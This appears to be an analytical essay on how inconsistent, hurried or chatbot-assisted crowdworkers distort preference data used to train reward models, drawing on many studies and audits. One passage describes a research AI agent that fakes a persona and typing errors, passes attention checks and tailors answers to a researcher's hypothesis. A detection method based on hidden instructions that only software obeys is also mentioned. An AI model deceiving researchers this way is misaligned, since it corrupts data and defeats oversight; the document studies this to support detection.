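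Their other reply, based on PRISM, is weaker. They argue that inattention can't easily explain why inconsistent ratings of greetings were all non-attitudes, while those of value-laden messages were mostly constructed preferences. But they used the type of message to decide which category each case belonged in, so their classification method partly produced the pattern.

Ghafouri and colleagues stress that these errors aren't random. If annotators consistently react to a phrase such as "ignoring alarms", collecting more labels won't cancel the error out. A statistician might suggest a richer noise model, since reward models already allow for noisy labels. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this idea, but such a model would have to represent the influence of wording explicitly, and requesters would need reworded pairs to estimate it.

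### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured inconsistency across all the PluriHarms ratings. They sorted the requests into themes, then divided how much each person's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of requests of the same size. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. They then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether each request scored above 50. They report that removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests.

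That figure is hard to reproduce from the paper's appendix, which gives 17 changed verdicts, or 11.3% of 150. Another 11 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the inconsistent half. Together these make 18.7%, so the authors may have added the two, or the simulation may have covered fewer than 150 requests. Some verdicts would probably also change if researchers removed a random half, because so many requests are borderline.

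The ratio mostly keeps annotators from looking consistent just because they rate everything near the top of the scale. If someone's scores all lie between 90 and 100, they also vary little across random sets, so the ratio isn't automatically low. But an annotator who gives 100 to every request about weapons, and a wide range of scores to everything else, gets a ratio of zero for weapons. This person may find all those requests equally harmful, or may have wanted to score some of them above 100. The link between consistency and strictness could partly reflect the scale's upper limit.

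A bigger problem is that an annotator's scores can vary within a theme without being inconsistent. Someone who gives 5 to a question about how locks work and 95 to a request for help with a silent burglary is making a sensible distinction, but the gap between the scores raises their ratio. Excluding people with high ratios could therefore remove some of the most discerning annotators.

### The same comparison three days later

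A simpler test of preference labels is to have the same people compare the same answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. Participants rated which of two side-by-side answers they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

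If we ignore ties and treat the two choices as independent, we would expect 68% agreement from people who pick the answer they usually favour four times in five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Their choices are far from random, but a single label still contains a lot of noise. With only 75 comparisons, the 68% could be off by about 11 points either way. The "slightly better" votes were so unstable that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models.

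People give more stable ratings on some questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Similarity is easier to see on the page than quality, so the comparison suggests that the instability comes more from the question than from the annotators. However, the two studies count agreement differently, and a one-point change on a preference scale could turn a slight preference into a tie.

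Companies could run such checks cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. On a $5,000 project with 10,000 annotations, repeating 5% would add $250.

### Why a stable label may still be compliance

Passing a consistency check doesn't show that a label expresses approval. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency isn't sufficient for validity. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable labels, even if the requester meant something else. Repeating the comparison also can't distinguish Ruth, who votes for the gentle review because of the warmth rule, from Paul, who votes for it because he likes it.

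Compliance may be steadier than taste, because a written rule doesn't change with the annotator's mood. Suppose half of a company's labels follow a clear rule and annotators repeat them 95% of the time, while the other half express personal taste and annotators repeat them 68% of the time. If the company keeps only the repeated labels, the share based on the rule rises from 50% to 58%. This gives the company's own guidelines more weight in the dataset, though the company may believe it has only removed noise and kept human preferences.

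### What haste does to a vote

An annotator who earns 50 cents per comparison makes $6 an hour by spending five minutes on each and $15 an hour by spending two. A timer that closes the task after two minutes also hurries people who would rather take their time.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to surveys. Eckman and colleagues list four steps in answering a question properly: understanding it, searching memory, forming a judgement and fitting that judgement to the available options. People who satisfice cut some of these steps short. They may take the first acceptable option or give the same answer to every question in a list. Some learn to say "no" when "yes" leads to further questions. An annotator who had to write a longer explanation for every "much better" might similarly learn to choose "slightly better" to avoid the extra writing.

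Haste can also mean weighing the answers honestly but stopping too soon. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, which *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) calls the dominant model of choice and response time. Imagine that an annotator keeps a running tally while thinking about two answers. The tally starts at zero and wanders at random, but tends to move towards the answer they favour at an average speed v, the drift. When it reaches a threshold, a in one direction or -a in the other, they vote. If the random part has a standard size of 1, the chance of voting for the favoured answer is

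1/(1 + exp(-2va))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with 2va in place of the difference in scores. Suppose annotators favour the blunt review with a drift of 0.5. With a threshold of 1, 73% of them vote for it. If they hurry and lower the threshold to 0.4, the share falls to 60%. Their average time is (a/v) × tanh(va), where tanh is a standard function that levels off at 1. It falls from 0.92 units to 0.16, a saving of about five-sixths, and the review's lead in the reward model shrinks from 1 point to 0.4.

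Hurrying in this way never reverses a majority, because the chance of choosing the blunt review stays above 50% as long as the drift favours it. If everyone hurried equally on every pair, all the leads would shrink by the same factor and the order of the answers would stay the same. But real haste is probably uneven, because long answers take longer to read and a fixed time limit leaves less time to think about them.

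### Shortcuts that can reverse a majority

Hurried annotators can also use a rule of thumb unrelated to their preference, such as choosing the longer answer. Suppose the gentle review is longer, and 73% of annotators would choose the blunt one if they read both. If 40% of annotators just pick the longer review, the blunt review gets 73% of the remaining votes, or 44% overall, and the gentle review wins the majority.

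Choosing the first answer can do the same damage if the gentle review always comes first. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) includes both satisficing and relying too much on the first information one sees in its list of biases. Requesters can deal with the effect of order by shuffling the reviews. The blunt review then comes first half the time and wins with 64%, just as if the 40% had clicked at random. Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of length, because the gentle review is longer wherever it appears.

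Kirk and colleagues instructed their models to answer in 50 words or fewer to limit the influence of length, but longer answers still scored higher. Length and other style features, such as refusals and numbered lists, together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Extra words can also make an answer better, so annotators who prefer longer answers aren't necessarily taking a shortcut.

### Using response times

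Some researchers want to record how long annotators take and use those times to train better reward models. According to *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), psychological experiments have found that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats response times as a sign of how strongly someone prefers an answer. If two annotators both vote for the blunt review, the one who decided at once may prefer it much more strongly.

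However, a quick vote can also come from a hurried annotator. In the drift-diffusion example, people with a weak preference and a threshold of 0.4 take 0.16 units of time on average. People with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 6.3 take the same time, but they almost always choose the blunt review. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that everyone has the same threshold and estimates the strength of a preference by dividing the vote by the time taken. If two groups have the same preference, but one hurries with a threshold of 0.4 while the other uses 1, the hurried group's average vote divided by its average time is 2.5 times as large. A company that paid per item and used this method could therefore give extra weight to its most careless annotators' votes.

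Differences in reading speed also make labeling times harder to interpret. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Much of that must have been reading, so the slowest annotator may just read slowly. The researchers kept an unusually fast annotator, a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, partly because leaving out this person's votes changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points. But one person's votes have a limited effect on an overall rate. With six annotators, a shift of 1.9 points would mean that the fast one's win rate differed from the others' average by about 11 points.

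### Measured effects of fatigue and speed

There is little direct evidence on tired annotators. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that the quality of simple A-or-B preference labels fell by 0.08 per hour during long sessions, compared with 0.03 for the method the paper proposes. Each group had only five annotators, and the authors were promoting their own method, so the figures suggest that quality declines but do not reliably show how fast.

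Similar patterns appear in other kinds of labelling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. Similar texts in a row could also lengthen the runs. Eckman and colleagues cite a study in which annotators flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive as they went on. Either tiredness or the order of the tweets could explain this.

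None of these studies randomly assigned time limits to people comparing AI answers, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Eckman and colleagues report that in surveys, messages asking people who click too fast to slow down have worked without making them quit. A company could show such messages to a random half of its annotators and look at pairs in which the shorter answer is usually the favourite. If the messages only increased the shorter answer's majority, the hurried votes had mostly been noisy, but if they turned a minority into a majority, annotators had probably been using length as a shortcut.

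## How often crowdworkers use language models to do the work

Hurried annotators can also let a chatbot choose for them, but no published study seems to have measured how often this happens in preference annotation. The best estimate for paid online studies in general comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which compared workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records and found that ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of their submissions.

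The 408 workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories for an earlier study. They made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers sent ChatGPT a message during 1.76% of these submissions, and the researchers used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer in those cases. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and agreed with the model on 88. Even if the model made many mistakes, the rate in these histories can't be above 1.76%. The true rate could be higher than 1% because about three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, and the researchers didn't have those histories. It could also be lower, because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average Prolific worker.

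In the same group, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. That could still reflect rare use, because these workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Someone who uses a chatbot on an average of one task in a thousand has an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750 tasks.

The top 21 users, 5% of the workers, made 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate falls to 0.4%. The published figures imply that even they had help on only about 6% of their submissions on average. A project's rate will therefore depend heavily on whom it recruits, especially if the project is small. Anthropic's early work relied largely on 20 crowdworkers. A group of that size drawn at random from a similar pool would have a 64% chance of including at least one of the top 5%.

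Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help with a study. The rest took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit something without identifying themselves. Each person reads a list of statements and reports only how many are true of them. Some lists include a statement about having used AI on a study. The difference in average count between lists with and without that statement estimates the share of people who have used AI this way. That estimate was 14%, not significantly higher than the 11% from direct questioning.

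Both figures look low next to the 68%. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, and if they behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole sample should have said yes. The donors may have completed more studies, and people may also forget a single use among hundreds of tasks. In another survey, about a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions, according to an article by Zulkey (2024) for Stanford's business school. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about collecting data from crowdworkers, and nine admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of that survey.

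### Software that takes the whole survey

Workers can consult ChatGPT while doing a task, or have an AI agent complete it for them. Westwood (2025) built such an agent for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. It took on an invented persona, remembered its earlier answers and typed with plausible mistakes, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Westwood also reports that the agent could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that supported it. This resembles a demand effect, but it doesn't come from a participant's wish to please the researcher.

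Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that finishing one survey from a link is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code. They have an interest in the dispute, since one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. But they are right that a demonstration doesn't show how many such agents are in use.

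Two audits in 2026 tried to measure how often crowdworkers use language models. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and in 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged responses were poor enough to resemble the output of older scripted bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the audit and built the detector, which correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

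In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried twelve tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that best separated the two groups. These checked for unnatural typing, superhuman knowledge, suspicious Google reCAPTCHA scores, and obedience to instructions in transparent text that only software would read. In their audit, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. The researchers published their audit materials.

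MTurk's rates are now history. The platform closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Any detector misses some AI answers and flags some human ones. Its sensitivity is the share of AI answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human answers that it correctly doesn't flag. The flagged share therefore has two parts:

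flagged = true rate × sensitivity + (1 - true rate) × (1 - specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% flags 30% of answers as written with a language model. If its specificity is 90%, the true rate of model use is 0.20/0.70, or 29%. If its specificity is 75%, the true rate is 0.05/0.55, or 9%, because most of the flags are false alarms. A researcher who doesn't know the specificity can't tell which rate is correct.

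In a study by Zhang and colleagues, five of the 211 in-person participants failed a test, so the specificity was about 97.6%. The sensitivity was 100% for commercial agents working alone, but only 67% for ChatGPT's Atlas browser when a person helped it. The table shows the formula's results for both cases.

| Platform | Failed a test | True rate if the tests flag every AI user | True rate if they flag two-thirds |
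|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% | 6% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% | 10% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% | 13% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% | 15% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% | 19% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 18% | 27% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 40% | 60% |

These corrections still assume that people at home behave like people sitting with a research assistant. But people at home can look things up and paste text, which may make them fail the tests. If the specificity online were 94% instead of 97.6%, Prolific's corrected rate would be zero. The samples were also small, between 76 and 205 people per platform, and Prolific's failure rate didn't differ significantly from the in-person group's. People pasting text may explain part of the disagreement between the audits, since Prolific's detector checks for automated browsers and wouldn't necessarily flag them.

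*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compares answers from seven survey studies and reports a significantly higher share of AI-generated ones after 2022. The earlier studies provide another way to estimate the detector's false alarm rate, because nearly any flag on an answer from before ChatGPT must be a mistake.

### Why writing tasks gave much higher rates

The best-known early estimates came from a task that suits a chatbot unusually well. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 MTurk workers to condense the abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words. They recorded keystrokes and trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed. The classifier labelled 46% of the 46 new summaries as synthetic when the threshold was a probability above 50%, and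 33% when the threshold was 98%. Because the sample was tiny, the uncertainty range for even the lower estimate runs from 20% to 45%.

Keystroke records gave some support for the classifier's labels. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Workers pasted text into the other 41, but they often pasted phrases from the abstract itself, so pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use.

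In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific with 168 workers and no instructions about AI. Their paper, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), puts the rate of AI use at around 30%. In a second experiment, with 720 workers, the rate varied widely with how it was measured. Among workers under no restrictions, the classifier put AI use at 28%, while 16% admitted it and only 11% had left clear evidence, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in stray text from ChatGPT's web page. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers who had left such evidence admitted using AI.

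The suspected AI summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for summaries that the classifier considered human. They were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27%. The original task was meant to show how people lose information when they summarise, so AI summaries would not serve its purpose even if they were accurate.

Later studies used ordinary survey questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use when a worker copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted at least one passage per written question, or admitted using AI. At least one of these criteria applied to 8% of workers on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. All the Prolific workers, including those under suspicion, denied using AI. In a pilot study reported in *Recognising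 and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found that 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with a written question. One answer included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", but the 45% is closer to an upper limit on AI use than an estimate of it.

Rates of 30% for summaries and 1% for all submissions can both be right, because Sehgal and colleagues covered more than 127,000 studies, most of which probably didn't involve summarizing medical abstracts.

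### Whether the rates carry over to comparisons

Unlike summarising, comparing two answers produces only a click, which a worker can make without help. A lazy annotator can save more time by clicking at random than by pasting the request and both answers into a language model. A click also contains no text for a classifier to examine, so a low measured rate of language model use could reflect poor detection.

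The chat histories contain the conversation even when the worker submits only a click. In 53% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied a choice, a rating or another answer within fixed limits. In 55%, it answered a subjective question, such as one about attitudes, preferences or evaluations. Workers therefore ask chatbots for opinions they could have given with a click. This happened in about half a percent of all submissions, but that figure doesn't measure the rate among tasks that consist entirely of comparisons.

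Some features of preference annotation could make chatbot use more common. In the chat histories, AI assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and comparing long technical answers is often both. Gold questions make random clicking risky, but a chatbot may answer them correctly. Some requesters, such as NVIDIA, also require written reasons, which would make a chatbot tempting even to workers who had already chosen a response.

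*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* says that asking people to explain their answers was best practice until recently, because simple bots could tick boxes but couldn't write convincing explanations. Now, when a justification sounds like ChatGPT, the requester can't tell whether the annotator chose the blunt review and asked the chatbot to write 30 words in its favour, or asked the chatbot to do both. The label expresses the annotator's view only in the first case.

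Xu and Malkin have some evidence that workers use AI for written answers but not for multiple-choice ones. Their survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that three current chatbots answered correctly. Only 67% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of everyone else. If the suspected users had pasted in that question too, they should have done better than the others. They seem to have used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. If so, AI-written text would be a sign that a worker labeled hastily, not necessarily that AI chose the labels. However, most of the suspected users came from MTurk, where careless clicking was a problem long before chatbots.

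### What is known about OpenAI's contractors

Insiders have described AI use in professional annotation, but there is no measured rate. One contractor on an OpenAI project told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that it is the surest way to get removed quickly. The contractor said reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another contractor, who shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work, admitted having "needed a little boost".

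According to an internal document, reviewers who check other contractors' work on OpenAI's projects detect AI use by looking for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They should judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools aren't reliable, and they may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would help contractors hide their AI use.

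This is sensible but limited, and nobody has published how often these reviewers are right. When Xu and Malkin had two people judge whether survey answers came from AI, the raters missed 11 of the people flagged by the copy-and-paste tests and suspected six others. A contractor who pastes only the comparison and types the reason by hand could also go undetected.

Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. The company said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. It didn't say how many people it had removed, and that number would be hard to interpret because better detection and more cheating would both raise it.

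Research platforms are far more lenient. Researchers on Prolific approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions in the chat histories, almost the same rate as for other work. Among assisted submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues also found 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI, and researchers had paid for all of them. If vendors do dismiss people they catch using AI, their annotators have a much stronger reason than Prolific workers to avoid it or to hide it.

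### Measures that reduce it

The second Veselovsky experiment on Prolific tested two ways to prevent AI use. The researchers asked some workers not to use AI, and for some they displayed the abstract as an image or disabled pasting. The table shows the classifier's estimate of AI use for each combination.

| | No hurdle | Abstract as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
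| Request to use "your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request or a hurdle did little alone, but combining the request with either hurdle cut the rate of language model use by over 40%. The gentle hint that workers use their own words had no detectable effect. However, workers whom the researchers directly asked not to use AI kept fewer of the essential keywords, even when the classifier labeled their summaries human-written.

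Xu and Malkin's results are less clear. After they asked Prolific workers to avoid AI, the number suspected of using it fell from four in 50 to none, which could easily be chance. On MTurk, they disabled pasting and estimated that at least 27.5% of workers still used AI. Another 29% or so gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Some workers may do a task badly if they can't delegate it to AI.

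A written request not to use AI may deter AI agents more than it deters people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to complete their survey. Google's Gemini always refused. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 runs of the ordinary version but refused all 30 when the survey asked for answers without AI, and Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30. These refusals don't prevent someone from asking a chatbot a survey question without mentioning the survey.

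The hurdles also suit preference annotation poorly, because checking facts is harder without copying text and current chatbots can read screenshots. Focusing on the few workers who account for most of the problem may be more useful. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining warning signs from many studies to identify them. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, propose recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting only those who gave good data to the main one. This would help in annotation if heavy users of language models behaved the same way in the first study as they do later, when the work has become tedious.

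Cameras and identity checks would be harder to evade. But Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) warn in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that the people most likely to refuse them include undocumented workers and political minorities. A company that wants to know what a broad public approves of could end up with more human labels, but from a narrower group.

### What the chatbot's verdicts do to a dataset

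Suppose 40% of annotators would choose the gentle review of the poem on their own judgement, but a popular chatbot chooses it 80% of the time. If annotators take 30% of the labels from the chatbot, the gentle review's share is

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%

The gentle review, once the minority choice, is now the majority choice, and a reward model trained on these labels would score it slightly higher. The chatbot's verdicts change the winner once they make up more than a quarter of the labels, which random clicking could never do.

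At the 1% rate from Prolific, the gentle review would get 40.4%, and the winner would change only on pairs where people were already split almost evenly. At such low rates, the main danger is uneven use. A single annotator who delegates everything and supplies 4% of the data would raise the gentle review's share to 41.6%, and model use could be much higher on some kinds of request, such as long technical ones that few people want to read.

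Majority voting gives limited protection against chatbot labels. If annotators independently use the same chatbot for 30% of labels and each pair has three labels, at least two of the three will come from the chatbot on about 22% of pairs. When two chatbot labels match, they outvote a human who disagrees. Matching labels also raise the agreement rate, so the requester may think the annotators who used the chatbot are the most reliable in the pool.

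Zhang and colleagues give a real example of a shifted average from the end of their survey, where they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among the in-person participants. After they excluded MTurk respondents who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The researchers conclude that AI responses can distort results. However, some of the excluded respondents may have used AI because they sincerely thought it acceptable, in which case excluding them removed a genuine opinion.

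Using a chatbot to produce preference labels raises a further problem because the chatbot was itself trained on earlier preference labels. An annotator who asks ChatGPT to compare two answers from another company's model may submit a judgment influenced by OpenAI's guidelines. The other company would then be paying to train its chatbot partly on a competitor's preferred style.

### When the chatbot agrees with the majority

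Crowdworkers' use of chatbots might not matter if chatbots judge as people do. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether replacing human annotators with a model is justified. The test requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and checks whether the model's labels are as good as those of a randomly chosen annotator, for example by being as close to the majority's. The paper reports results for six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one wording of the instructions.

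They chose the best result from several models and prompts, which makes passing easier. But those models are now well out of date, and newer ones would presumably do better. For a requester who wants guidelines applied consistently, in the role Coyne calls extension, a chatbot's label may be as useful as a person's. The requester could still reasonably object to paying an annotator for labels it could have bought directly for much less.

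A chatbot that always matches the majority can still distort the record of people's preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer the blunt review and the chatbot chooses it every time. If the chatbot supplies 30% of the labels, the blunt review's share rises to 72%, and its lead in the Bradley-Terry formula more than doubles, from 0.4 points to 0.9. The 40% who prefer the gentle review lose much of their influence. Calderon and colleagues criticise measures based on majority votes because they don't capture differences between individuals, and offer a version of their test for subjective tasks that gives weight to minority opinions.

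Even a chatbot that reproduced the 60–40 split exactly would only be predicting what people approve of. If Ruth pastes in the two reviews and submits its answer, "gentle", without reading either, the label doesn't express her approval or anyone else's. The prediction might be right today but wrong in a year if tastes change, and more labels produced this way wouldn't reveal the change.

Ruth might instead read both reviews, ask the chatbot for a second opinion and agree with it. The label would then express her approval, even though the chatbot helped form it. In the chat histories, 40% of assisted submissions contained only one exchange with ChatGPT, so many workers were evidently consulting it on particular questions and doing the rest themselves. The histories record what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the worker agreed.
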